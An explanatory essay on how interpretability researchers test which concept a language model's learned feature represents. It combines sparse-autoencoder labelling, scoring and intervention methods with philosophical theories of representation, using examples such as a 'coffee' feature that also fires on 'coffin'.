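# How to test which concept a neural network's learned feature represents

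## Learned features, concepts and what has to be shown

In machine learning, interpretability is the study of how a neural network gets from its input to its output. A neural network is a program with a very large number of values that an automatic training process adjusts. Developers design this process but don't decide what the network learns from it. To find out what it has learned, researchers look inside the trained network for recurring patterns, which they call features and name in ordinary language. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) mentions several features that the AI company Anthropic reported finding in its language model Claude 3 Sonnet, including "Golden Gate Bridge", "code error" and "gender bias awareness".

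A feature's name is a hypothesis, and it may be wrong even when it looks obvious. A mistake can matter a good deal, because one purpose of the research is to let people monitor or suppress particular topics and tendencies inside a model. Someone who turns down a feature called "gender bias" needs to know that the feature represents gender bias.

### Activations, directions and features

A network computes in layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, and these numbers are the network's activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model that anyone can download, each layer outputs about 4,000 numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word).

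The simplest approach, used in early work, is to interpret the positions in such a list, the neurons, one at a time. This often fails. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that many neurons respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts. A popular explanation is that networks store more features than they have neurons by overlapping the features, although this remains a hypothesis for large language models. Researchers have therefore turned from single neurons to directions, which are fixed combinations of many neurons.

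A small invented example shows how one reads a direction. Take a layer with only three neurons, and let the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) be the proposed "coffee" feature. The sentence "She ordered an espresso" produces the activations (2, 1, 0). To measure the feature, multiply the matching entries and add up the results, an operation called the dot product:

(0.6 × 2) + (0.8 × 1) + (0 × 0) = 2.0

The sentence "The train was late" produces (0.5, −0.5, 3), and the same calculation gives 0.3 − 0.4 + 0 = −0.1. So the feature is clearly active on the first sentence and practically inactive on the second. The second list contains the largest number, 3, but the neuron that produced it has zero weight in this direction.

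The method assumes the linear representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activation space, the dot product of an activation with that direction measures roughly how strongly the concept is present, and adding or subtracting the direction changes the network's behaviour accordingly. Barez and colleagues regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation for some concepts, since researchers have found representations that no single direction captures.

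Researchers commonly find directions in two ways. One is to start from a concept and train a probe. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, defines a probe as a classifier that takes in an activation and outputs probabilities for the possible values of some property, such as "noun" and "verb". The researcher collects examples with known answers, trains the probe on the activations they produce in a layer, and tests it on further examples. If the probe does well, the property is decodable from that layer, but the network may not use the information. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, point out that a rat's brain might hold details of the texture of a maze's walls in a form that a simple decoder could read, even if those details don't help the rat find its way.

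A sparse autoencoder starts without any concept. It is a second, smaller network, which converts an activation list *h* into a much longer list *z* and then tries to rebuild *h* from *z*. In the standard version, training reduces the quantity

‖*h* − D(*z*)‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

where D(*z*) is the rebuilt list. The first term measures the error of the reconstruction. The second adds up the sizes of the entries in *z*, so that most entries end up at zero, and λ sets how much this matters relative to accuracy. Each entry of *z* has its own direction, and the autoencoder thus expresses any activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The autoencoders that Ronge and colleagues used for Llama 3.1 8B have about 32,000 entries for each layer.

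Nobody can read 32,000 entries for every layer, so another language model usually writes the labels. It receives passages on which a feature is active and proposes a description. A model then uses the description to predict the feature's activity on other passages, and the label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity. Ronge and colleagues observe that such a label depends only on what activates the feature, not on the feature's effect on the model. The dictionary also may not be an inventory of the network's own parts. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers train the same autoencoder on the same data from a different random starting point, often fewer than half of the features recur.

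### Vehicle and content

Philosophers of mind distinguish the vehicle of a representation, which is the internal thing that does the representing, from its content, which is what it represents. On a map, the lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. In the invented example above, the vehicle is the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the content, if the label is right, is coffee.

Interpretability researchers use the word "feature" both for something inside a network and for a property of its input. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples from two influential papers. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that "features are connected by weights", which can only be true of something inside the network, but they also described neurons that recognise "dog related features, including heads", which are outside it. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues mostly used the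 word for properties of the input, such as the colour red, but then slipped into using it for directions in the activations.

Later papers still disagree on what "feature" means. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) reports that the word is used for single neurons, directions and components of circuits (the parts of a network that together produce some behaviour), and attributes this variety to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) uses "feature" for a pattern in the input data and a separate term, "feature vector", for the direction that encodes it.

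Some of this is harmless, but the choice of definition can hide the question being tested. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a structure in the activations that predicts the presence of a concept and is causally relevant to it. A "coffee feature" is then related to coffee by definition, and the open question is whether a given direction counts as a feature at all. Ronge and colleagues use the word for a unit of a sparse autoencoder, which leaves its relation to any human concept open. The second usage is safer here, with "feature" meaning the vehicle (the part of the model that carries the content) and "label" meaning the words somebody has attached to it. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, add a practical reason to keep the two apart. Finding out what contents a model represents and finding out which parts of the model carry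 them are different lines of research, and a researcher may locate a vehicle precisely while still being mistaken about its content.

### Same extension, different concept

The obvious way to check a feature's label is to see whether the feature is active on the right things. A term's extension is the set of things it applies to. If a feature is active on everything in the extension of "coffee" and on nothing else, it may seem that there is nothing left to show.

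W. V. Quine's *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951) gives the standard counterexample. The descriptions "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" perhaps apply to exactly the same animals, but they differ in meaning. A feature might be active on every sentence about a dog, a trout or a hen, and inactive on every sentence about a fern or a stone. Both descriptions fit this record, and if they do apply to the same animals, testing sentences about more animals will not tell us which one the feature represents. The descriptions support different inferences, since a heart is a reason to expect a pulse and kidneys are a reason to expect urine.

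Researchers can partly solve this problem with a language model, because a text can describe animals that do not exist. They can write a story about a creature with a heart and no kidneys and check whether the feature is active. But this only works if some consistent description fits one concept and not the other. In plane geometry, every equilateral triangle is necessarily equiangular and vice versa, so no such description exists. The concepts are still different, because one is about sides and the other about angles, and a person can have the first without having thought of the second.

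In practice, the problem is often simpler. Two concepts differ in extension, but the examples used to produce the label don't show the difference. Ronge and colleagues examined a feature in Llama 3.1 8B with the automatic label "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences". It was active on exposure to loud noise and to new ideas, as expected from the label, but it was also strongly active on text about a photographer adjusting a camera to get the right exposure for a sunset.

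### Why a representation must be able to be wrong

Widening a label to cover every counterexample, such as the photographer, makes the label impossible to refute. This is a defect because nothing could then count as an error.

Harding proposes three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible, at least in principle, for the pattern to misrepresent the property. To motivate the third condition, Harding imagines a language model that judges whether sentences are grammatical and wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". A natural explanation is that the model represented "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation makes sense only if the pattern that represents "verb" can occur when the word is a noun. According to the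 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, many philosophers go further and regard the capacity for misrepresentation as essential to genuine representation.

Theories that tie content to causes have difficulty meeting this condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* discusses this difficulty as the disjunction problem, a name the philosopher Jerry Fodor made familiar. Dogs cause a certain mental symbol to occur, but a blow to the head occasionally causes it too. If the symbol means whatever causes it, then it means "dog or blow to the head", and a person who has the symbol after being hit makes no mistake. Baker and colleagues give a version from neuroscience, based on the fact that people sometimes see a face in an electric outlet. If a brain area responded to outlets exactly as it does to faces, then as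 a mere carrier of information it would represent "face or outlet", and would do so correctly every time. Counting the response to an outlet as an error requires something besides the response itself, such as the task of recognising other people.

The coffins in the title of Ronge and colleagues' paper raise the same problem for a language model. A feature in layer 29 of Llama 3.1 8B had the automatic label "references to coffee", but it was active on "coffin" as well. If the feature represents coffee, its activity on "coffin" is an error. If it represents the letters "coff", there is no error on "coffin", but the label could still fail, for example if the feature turned out to be silent on "coffer". A label such as "coffee, coffins, and whatever else activates this feature" could not fail on any text at all. It is correct by definition, and for that reason it gives nobody any idea of what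 the feature will do next. (The evidence favours the letters. When the experimenters suppressed the feature and gave the model the beginning of a sentence about a funeral, it avoided "coffin" and wrote "casket".)

A fuller account of the network's workings does not remove the difficulty, as Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) show in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. In their example, a system sees two shapes and two faces and has to say whether the shapes stand in the same relation as the faces, meaning that both pairs match or both differ. One simple algorithm for this has an intermediate step whose content is "the two faces have the same expression". Suppose a network follows this algorithm, except that one mismatched pair of faces puts it into the state it normally enters for matching pairs, so it gives the wrong answer. The network seems to have misrepresented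 the pair, but a slightly more complicated algorithm that treats the pair as a special case describes the network without exception and implies no misrepresentation. Geiger and colleagues conclude that misrepresentation in such cases depends on being able to prefer a description that fits slightly less well, perhaps because it is simpler and more useful for prediction.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) drops Harding's third condition, that a representation must be capable of error. Harding included it on the grounds that misrepresentation should explain a system's failures as representation explains its successes. The paper argues that neither explains anything alone, so a test of whether something is a representation need not include the possibility of error. That may be right about what counts as a representation, but an all-purpose label is still open to the objection that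 no observation could count against it.

### Changing the internal state

Because several labels fit the same records of activity, researchers also intervene by changing an internal state directly and observing what the network then does. They do this in three main ways.

Ablation removes a feature or sets it to a neutral value. In the espresso example, subtracting 2.0 times the coffee direction turns (2, 1, 0) into (0.8, −0.6, 0), whose dot product with the direction is zero.

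Steering adds or strengthens a feature to push the output towards the supposed concept. Ronge and colleagues tested this with the prompt "My favorite drink is", which the unaltered model completed with a margarita. When they strengthened a different coffee feature, in layer 18, the model completed it with coffee.

Patching means running the network on one input while overwriting an internal state with its value on another input. In the invented example, the −0.1 from the late train would replace the 2.0 from the espresso.

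As a working hypothesis, Ronge and colleagues adopt a definition by Freiesleben that combines the two kinds of evidence. Part of a network represents a concept if it is active on instances of the concept and manipulating it changes the role the concept plays in the network's predictions. This definition requires more than activity alone, but it may still not require enough. A feature for the letters "coff" is active whenever the word "coffee" appears, and suppressing it would plausibly make the model avoid that word, so the feature could pass both tests for the concept of coffee without representing it.

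We still need to know what makes a feature represent one concept rather than another that fits much of the same evidence. Williams and colleagues ask, for example, what makes a representation one of cats rather than of "cat-shaped things". One view is that a feature represents whatever it reliably responds to. Another is that it represents the concept whose inferences it supports. On this view, the feature's inferential role, meaning what counts as a reason for applying the concept and what follows from applying it, would settle whether it represents hearts or kidneys. A third view is that what a feature represents depends on what the network uses it for. Defenders of this view often spell it out through causal abstraction, a formal correspondence between the workings of the network and those of a simpler algorithm. Sceptics doubt that the question always has an answer in human terms, because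 a network may have learned something that no single human concept fits.

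## The view that a feature represents what it responds to

On the simplest view, a feature represents coffee if it is active on text about coffee and almost never on anything else. A researcher can find this out by reading the text that activates it.

This view has several advantages. The evidence is public, since anyone with a copy of the network can run the same passages through it and get the same activations, so people who disagree about a label can argue over the same examples. Recording when a feature is active takes only one ordinary run of the network per passage. It also requires no theory of how the network goes on to use the feature, and nobody has a complete theory of that for large networks. Finally, the method can be applied to very large numbers of features. Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's language model Gemma 2, includes dictionaries of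 about a million features, which is too many for specialists to study individually by hand.

### Making and scoring a label

The standard labelling procedure dates from 2023, when researchers at OpenAI used it on single neurons. A researcher first runs a large body of text through the network and collects passages on which the feature is strongly active. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) searched 2 million tokens and kept 15 excerpts per feature, the ten with the strongest activity and five from a sample weighted towards strong activity. Each excerpt was the activating token with ten tokens on either side. In the standard procedure, a language model then proposes a label from excerpts like these, and a second model, which sees the label but not the activations, predicts the feature's activity on new text.

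Researchers compare the predictions with the actual activity in several ways. The correlation score mentioned earlier belongs to simulation scoring, in which the second model predicts a number for every token (the score is 1 if predicted and actual activity rise and fall exactly together, 0 if there is no linear relation). Detection and fuzzing are cheaper because they need only yes-or-no answers. In detection, the model judges whether the feature is active anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage carry marks, and the model judges whether the marked tokens fit the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, grades such answers by balanced accuracy:

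½ × (share of active passages accepted + share of inactive passages rejected)

Guessing gives a score of 0.5. A stricter test would replace the feature's activations with the predicted ones and check whether the network still worked, but routine labelling only compares the two.

### Strong activity and weak activity

Many wrong labels probably come from the choice of passages, because the passages that activate a feature most strongly may not be typical. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), an early study of sparse autoencoders at Anthropic, distinguishes two things that a good label should get right. A feature is specific to a context if the context is usually present when the feature is active, and sensitive to the context if the feature is usually active when the context is present.

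Suppose a million tokens include 400 about coffee, and a feature labelled "coffee" is active on 1,000 of the million. The invented figures below group the active tokens by activation strength.

| Activity of the feature | Tokens | Of these, about coffee | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 100 | 98 | 98% |
| Medium | 300 | 162 | 54% |
| Weak | 600 | 60 | 10% |
| All active tokens | 1,000 | 320 | 32% |

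A language model that sees the fifteen strongest excerpts will probably see nothing but coffee, and "coffee" is the obvious label. The feature is fairly sensitive, since it is active on 320 of the 400 coffee tokens, or 80%. But its specificity is only 32%. If the weak activity falls mostly on tea, bakeries and breakfast, "things found in a café" may be the better label, and nothing in the top examples would suggest it. (Statisticians usually define specificity differently, as the share of negative cases that a test leaves alone. By that definition this feature scores 99.9%, simply because most text has nothing to do with coffee.)

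Bricken and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in a feature for Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. That share rose to 98% where the feature was strongly active and fell to 25% where it was barely active. In a random sample of text, the feature was inactive on the Arabic prefix "al-", roughly the English "the", and a different feature was active in exactly those places.

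A feature that is barely active may have little effect on the output, in which case its weak activity hardly matters. In the one-layer network that Bricken and colleagues studied, this follows almost directly from how the network computes, but they concede that for deeper networks it rests on conjecture and rules of thumb. Strength of activity may also be a poor guide to importance. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to compute two properties of a list of zeros and ones: the value of one entry, and whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks learned to compute both without error, and each property determined a single output. Yet the easier property, the single entry's value, accounted for far more of the variation in the last layer before the output, partly because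 the networks had learned it first.

Tian and colleagues measured sensitivity without using labels. They gave a language model the 15 excerpts for a feature, had it write ten similar texts, and counted how many of them activated the feature. They tested features from a Gemma Scope dictionary of a million. Of the 1,347 tested features whose automatic labels scored at least 0.9, 82 activated on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. Human judges then rated 62 texts that had failed to activate their intended feature, mixed with genuine examples and unrelated texts. They rated 79% of the failed texts "indistinguishable" from the feature's own examples, compared with 83% of the genuine examples, so most of the failures were due to the features rather than the texts.

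Eighty-two out of 1,347 is only 6%, but the true share may be higher. Tian and colleagues first had to discard about four-fifths of the features they had sampled, either because there were too few examples or because the features stopped activating when the text around the activating token was shortened. The features that remained were probably the simpler ones. They also found that sensitivity falls, on average, as dictionaries get larger. One known cause is absorption, where a general feature such as "math" fails to activate on a passage because a narrower one, such as "algebra", activates instead. Such failures would matter to anyone using a feature labelled "harmful requests" as an alarm, and a label score of 0.9 does not reveal them.

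### What a high score is worth

A scorer can also do well for reasons unrelated to the label. Chen examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. In passages where the feature was active, the software marked only the tokens with fairly strong activity. In inactive passages, it placed a fixed number of marks, calculated from the number of tokens with any activity. As a result, the inactive passages had 3.6 marks on average and the active ones had 1.9. A scorer that knew the fixed number could answer "yes" whenever a passage had a different number of marks, and would reach a balanced accuracy of 0.969 without reading the label. The language models that read the labels reached 0.838.

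The language models do not seem to have used this shortcut. When Chen evened out the marks, the accuracy of the one original scorer that could be run again hardly changed. Chen also tested a different scorer on fresh passages cut at random points. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the feature's activity when it was given the right label, and 0.013 when it was given another feature's label, so labels do carry information about when features are active. Chen's result does mean that little can be concluded from the score alone, but Chen adds that it does not show published rankings of features to be wrong.

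In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) give more reason to worry about rankings. They varied the body of text, the random sample of examples, the model that writes the labels and the wording of the labels. Together these choices affected the scores more than the design of the autoencoder did, although researchers often use the scores to compare designs. For simulation scores on one small model, the random sample alone accounted for 59% of the variance and the design for less than 7%. The ten best-scoring features in one sample had no reliable overlap with the ten best in another. Detection was the most stable scoring method, and fuzzing was unreliable throughout.

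The most awkward result for the response view comes from networks with random weights. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of language models with random numbers and trained sparse autoencoders on the activations. In the larger models, the features often got label scores similar to those from the trained originals. Many of these features were active on just one token or a few. This can happen because even a random network starts from the same numbers each time the word "coffee" appears. When Heap and colleagues gave each occurrence of a word new random numbers, the label scores fell to around chance.

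A defender of the view can say that these labels are correct because the features do respond to those words. But that would mean a network can represent coffee without having learned anything about coffee or language.

### Dretske's theory of information

The philosopher Fred Dretske worked out what it takes for one thing to carry information about another. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, gives this definition, in which *r* is a signal, *s* is the thing it concerns, and *k* is whatever the receiver already knows. The signal *r* carries the information that *s* is F if and only if

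P(*s* is F | *r*, *k*) = 1, while P(*s* is F | *k*) < 1

A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank if, given the reading, it is certain that there is some. This is true even if nobody looks at the gauge. Tracks in the snow carry information about animals in the same way, and nothing prevents a random network from carrying information about its input.

Dretske's definition improves on a list of activating examples because it requires the dependence to be lawful. Suppose every sphere in some place happens to be plastic. A state that depends on an object's being spherical carries the information that the object is a sphere, but not that it is plastic, because the link between the two is accidental. This requirement helps somewhat with pairs like hearts and kidneys, but not where one property guarantees another. As Dretske points out, a signal that something is a square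 is also a signal that it is a rectangle. By the same reasoning, anything that carries the information that a triangle is equilateral also carries the information that it is equiangular.

Dretske accepts that a signal has many informational contents at once, but a feature's label is supposed to name only one. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, describes a case where researchers thought they had found an "airplane" detector in a network that classified scenes such as hangars. The network may instead have been detecting a shiny tube with horizontal bars, which occupies the same region as the airplane in photographs of aircraft. Similarly, a probe can pick up a property that merely accompanies its target.

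Requiring a probability of 1 is also very strict, and the Arabic feature falls short of it even at its strongest. Dretske considered a lower threshold, such as 0.9, but rejected it because a signal could then carry the information that something is F and the information that it is G without carrying the information that it is both. Information could also be lost in transmission. If one event makes a second 91% likely, and the second makes a third 91% likely, the first may make the third only about 83% likely. Sober, Shapiro and Roche, in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*, consider a much weaker condition, that a belief has a certain content when it is positively correlated with that content. But a coffee feature is also positively correlated with cups, mornings and bakeries, so something else would have to determine which of these the feature represents.

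### Horses, and cows at dusk

On Dretske's definition, a signal can carry the information that *s* is F only if *s* is F, so information cannot be false. That makes sense for information, but it leaves the response view with the disjunction problem. Suppose that horses activate some state, and so do cows seen at dusk. If the state represents whatever activates it, it represents "horse or cow at dusk", and its response to a cow at dusk is not a mistake.

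Excluding mistakes would not be enough to fix this view. Boghossian observes in *Naturalizing Content* that a thought about platypuses can cause a thought about cows, without any mistake, when no cow is present. Language models must do something similar all the time. A coffee feature might well be active at the end of "She couldn't face the morning without a cup of", before the word "coffee" appears.

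Jerry Fodor tried to solve the problem by proposing that the state represents the cause on which all its other causes depend. Cows at dusk activate the state only because horses do. If horses stopped activating it, cows would stop too, but horses would still activate it even if cows did not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that someone could activate the state in a brain directly with a microelectrode, whether or not horses could activate it. This objection is especially strong for artificial networks, because interpretability researchers routinely activate features directly when they steer them.

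A more popular answer is that what a state represents depends on its function. The height of a column of mercury depends on both temperature and air pressure, and which one it measures depends on whether someone is using the column as a thermometer or a pressure gauge. No one assigns functions to the parts of a brain, so philosophers have looked to history instead. In Dretske's later work, the relevant history is learning. As Stephen Stich summarises it, an internal state comes to control a movement because it indicates some condition, and indicating that condition thereby becomes its function. When the state later occurs without the condition, it fails to perform that function, and this counts as an error.

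Ruth Millikan puts more weight on whatever uses the state. In a frog, the visual system produces a signal, and the mechanism that shoots out the tongue consumes it. The signal represents whatever had to be present for the consumer to succeed in the way that kept such mechanisms in existence. Ancestral frogs survived because they caught food, so the signal represents food, and it is false when a small dark moving thing that is not food triggers it. Unlike Dretske's definition, this allows a signal to represent food even if it is often wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nicholas Shea excludes other things frogs needed, such as oxygen, by counting only conditions specific to the signal, since oxygen is present whether or not the signal occurs.

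Critics reply that history is often too coarse to settle what something represents. Every successful catch was of food and, normally, also of a small dark moving thing, so selection favoured responding to either. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, an essay on this indeterminacy, calls it one of the objections that philosophers have yet to answer satisfactorily. Fodor raised a similar difficulty about learning. Suppose a pupil has learned to recognise horses and, just after the last lesson, mistakes a cow at dusk for a horse. The same cow would have had the same effect just before the lesson ended, so the pupil may have been learning "horse or cow at dusk" all along.

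### What training on text selects for

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) treats a network's training history as a form of artificial selection, in which a pattern of weights gets its function from helping to reduce the loss, a measure of how badly the network predicts. This solves the problem of random networks. Their features respond to words, but no training shaped the weights, so on this view the features have no function and represent nothing. Fodor's pupil is also less of a problem, because a training run has a definite end. Researchers who have the training text can check whether it contained any cows at dusk, though the objection stands if it contained none.

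It is unclear, however, whether training would remove the response to cows. Bricken and colleagues use a small calculation to explain why a single neuron may respond to unrelated things. In their example, a network has one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common contexts, A, B, C and D, are each followed by a different word. If the neuron is on only for A, the network predicts correctly after A but must otherwise divide its probability equally among three words, so the average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the network always divides its probability between two words, and the average loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training would favour the second arrangement because its loss is lower. The neuron's function would then be to respond to "A or B", so appealing to its training history would not remove the disjunction.

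The other difficulty is that the network receives only text. Dretske worried about a comparable case, certain ocean bacteria containing tiny magnets that pull them down, away from oxygen that would kill them. The magnets' function could be to indicate oxygen-free water or to indicate magnetic north. The bacteria's history fits both, since they use magnetic north to find oxygen-free water. Likewise, a coffee feature's function could be to indicate the drink or to indicate a kind of text. Here the second answer looks stronger, because the feature lowers the loss when words that go with coffee follow, and it does so equally well when the coffee is fictional.

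Some philosophers resist this conclusion. Grzankowski (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, accepts that developers build and train these models by next-token prediction, but argues that prediction alone leaves some simple questions about them without a clear answer. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* cites models that play the board game Othello and appear to build an internal record of the board because it helps them predict the next move. If that is why training produced the record, its function is to track the board. Othello is a favourable case, though, because the list of moves determines the position of every piece, whereas a sentence about espresso doesn't determine what is in the cup.

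The content might also come from the language rather than the network. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) considers Millikan's account of words, on which a word has its function because speakers and hearers keep using it to get the same response, whatever is going on in the speaker's mind. On that account, the word "coffee" in a model's output might mean coffee, but this would not show what any feature inside the model represents.

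The appeal to training does give a usable answer for the feature that was active on both "coffee" and "coffin". The word "coffin" presumably appeared often in the model's training text, and activity that helped the model to write it would have lowered the loss there. So the activity on "coffin" is not an error, which agrees with the earlier evidence that the feature represents the letters. However, that evidence came from suppressing the feature rather than from the passages that activate it.

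## The view that a feature represents the concept whose inferences it supports

The passages that activate a feature often fit more than one concept, as in the example of hearts and kidneys. But people draw different conclusions from "has a heart" than from "has kidneys", and some philosophers hold that this difference makes them two concepts.

On this view, a feature represents coffee if it supports the same inferences in the network that the concept of coffee supports in a person. Someone who learns that a cup contains coffee will conclude that it contains a drink and probably caffeine, but will not conclude that it contains soup. A coffee feature should help the network do the same.

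### Meaning as a role in reasoning

Philosophers call the general theory inferential role semantics, or conceptual role semantics. In *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, Block (1986) traces it to the idea that a word's meaning is its use, and credits its revival mainly to Gilbert Harman, who was following Wilfrid Sellars.

In the 1950s Sellars drew attention to inferences such as "It is raining, so the streets will be wet". He thought this inference was good as it stood because of what "raining" and "wet" mean, although a logician might call it incomplete without the premise "If it is raining, the streets will be wet". Philosophers call an inference material if it depends in this way on the meanings of ordinary words. By contrast, "It is raining and cold, so it is raining" stays good whatever descriptions replace "raining" and "cold".

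In a simplified example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics*, having the concept of a vixen means being prepared to infer "it is a vixen" from "it is a female fox", and "it is a mammal" from "it is a vixen". The first inference gives a reason for applying the concept, and the second draws a consequence from applying it.

Harman's *(Nonsolipsistic) Conceptual Role Semantics* is about the use of symbols in thinking rather than in talking. Someone adding up a column of figures, for example, uses symbols but normally tells nobody anything until the calculation is over. Harman's clearest cases are logical. A concept C means "and" if it combines two thoughts, P and Q, into a third, C(P, Q), and the thinker finds it obvious that P and Q together imply C(P, Q) and that C(P, Q) implies each of them. Perception matters more for colour concepts, but they also have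 inferential roles. If a spot on an apple is red, for instance, it follows that the spot is not also green at the same time.

Harman adds that these roles belong to concepts, not to whole beliefs. The belief that you have bathed in Coca-Cola has no regular role in anyone's thinking, but its content is clear because its concepts have roles in other thoughts. This gives some reason to think features can be tested one at a time.

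Block describes what such a role would be for a symbol inside a brain or a computer. Suppose a system stores the sentence "FELIX IS A CAT → FELIX IS AN ANIMAL". The arrow means "if … then" if the sentence has the right effects in combination with others. Together with "FELIX IS A CAT", it should tend to make the system write "FELIX IS AN ANIMAL". Together with "FELIX IS NOT AN ANIMAL", it should tend to make the system write "FELIX IS NOT A CAT". If the question "IS FELIX AN ANIMAL?" comes up, the system should tend to search for "FELIX IS A CAT".

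Only some of a symbol's effects are part of its conceptual role. Block compares this with the culinary role of herring, which includes everything that connects herring with human dining but excludes their other effects, such as those on penguins. Similarly, a coffee feature may make the next word more likely to begin with "c", but this effect is not part of its conceptual role because it has nothing to do with what follows from a claim about coffee. Block's encyclopedia article *Semantics, conceptual role* (1998) also includes the effects that a state would have had in other circumstances. Researchers can find these effects in a network by intervening on it.

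Philosophers disagree about whether a concept's inferential role consists of the inferences a thinker is disposed to make or those a thinker ought to make. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Block and Harman among those who hold the first view and Robert Brandom among those who hold the second. The choice affects whether a network's inferences can be mistaken. Suppose a network always infers from "whale" that the animal is a fish. If the network's own dispositions fix the meaning, it has made no mistake and has a different concept. If the meaning depends on how people ought to use the word, the network can have the ordinary concept of a whale and be mistaken about whales.

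### Brandom's substitutions

Only whole sentences can serve as premises and conclusions, so a theory that bases meaning on inference has to explain how a single word gets its meaning. Brandom does this in *What Are Singular Terms, and Why Are There Any?* by looking at what happens when one expression replaces another.

One of Brandom's examples is the inference from "Benjamin Franklin invented bifocals" to "The first US Postmaster General invented bifocals". The inference is good because Franklin was the first Postmaster General. It would still be good if "walked" replaced "invented bifocals" in both sentences, so it depends on the two expressions for Franklin and not on what is said about him.

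A single commitment of this kind settles many inferences. Anyone who accepts that the inventor of bifocals was the first Postmaster General must also accept that if the inventor of bifocals was a printer, so was the first Postmaster General, and that if the inventor of bifocals spoke French, so did the first Postmaster General. The commitment also covers inferences between sentences that nobody has ever uttered. For Brandom, an expression's content is the whole set of such commitments linking it to other expressions.

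Substitutions between names work in both directions, but those between descriptions often work in only one. If Franklin walked, he moved, but he could have moved without walking. Brandom uses this difference to explain what names are. It also lets us rank general concepts by strength. "Walked" is stronger than "moved" because it has all the consequences of "moved" and more. Negation reverses the direction, so if Franklin did not move, he did not walk.

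Reports of belief are an exception. Someone may believe that the first Postmaster General was a printer without believing that the inventor of bifocals was, if they don't know that the two were the same man. Brandom sets such reports aside when defining the content of an expression.

Substitution partly helps with the earlier geometrical example. Every equilateral triangle is equiangular, but substitution can distinguish the two adjectives when they apply to other shapes, since an equilateral quadrilateral is a rhombus and an equiangular one is a rectangle. The phrases "equilateral triangle" and "equiangular triangle" are harder to separate, because in ordinary sentences about shapes either can replace the other without turning a good inference into a bad one. Harman's emphasis on immediate implications helps here. It follows at once that an equilateral triangle has equal sides, but it takes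 a proof to show that its angles are equal. A test on a network would therefore have to measure how readily the network reaches a conclusion, as well as whether it does.

### Putting a feature in place of a word

Brandom replaces words with other words. A researcher could instead replace a word with a feature and check whether the inferences survive. Suppose that a feature has the label "widower". (One could also search a network for any features that satisfy a list of relations, but here somebody has already found a feature and wants to know whether its label is right.)

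The researcher first lists conclusions that follow from "Alex is a widower", such as "Alex has been married", and others that do not, such as "Alex has never been married". The list should include difficult cases, because even a feature that only vaguely concerns people will lead the network to reject "Alex is a bridge".

The researcher then runs the network on "Alex is a widower" and records its activations at the word "widower", including how strongly the feature is active. The researcher also asks the network which conclusions follow from the sentence, and drops any it gets wrong. If the network makes a mistake with the word itself, the same mistake with the feature isn't evidence against the label.

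Now comes the substitution. The researcher runs the network on a sentence with a made-up word, "Alex is a dax", and puts the feature in at "dax". If *h*₀ is the list of activations at "dax", *d* is the feature's direction and *a* is the strength of the feature on "widower", the new activations are

*h*′ = *h*₀ + (*a* − *h*₀ · *d*) *d*

Here the dot is the dot product and *d* has length 1. The formula sets the feature's activity to *a* and adds nothing else from "widower".

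In the earlier coffee example, the coffee direction was (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the espresso sentence had a feature activity of 2.0. Suppose "She ordered a dax" produces the activations (0.5, 0.25, 1), which have a feature activity of 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. To raise it to 2.0, the researcher adds 1.5 times the direction and gets (1.4, 1.45, 1), which is still quite different from the espresso activations, (2, 1, 0). If the network nevertheless infers that she ordered a drink, the feature was enough to support that inference.

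The sentence uses "dax" instead of "widower" so that the network can't get information about widowers from the word itself. Keeping "widower" and deleting everything at that word except the feature wouldn't rule this out, because information about "widower" could already have reached later words from layers before the deletion. The network could then reach the right conclusions without the feature.

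The researcher then asks the network about each conclusion, for example "Does it follow that Alex has been married?", and compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no". After the substitution, "yes" should still be more probable than "no" for good conclusions and less probable for bad ones.

A useful control is to copy the entire list of activations from "widower" into "dax". If the good conclusions are still missing, the activations at one word in one layer are not enough to support them, and the feature's failure proves little. This could easily happen. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal, which a language model may encode in a complex way across several layers and components.

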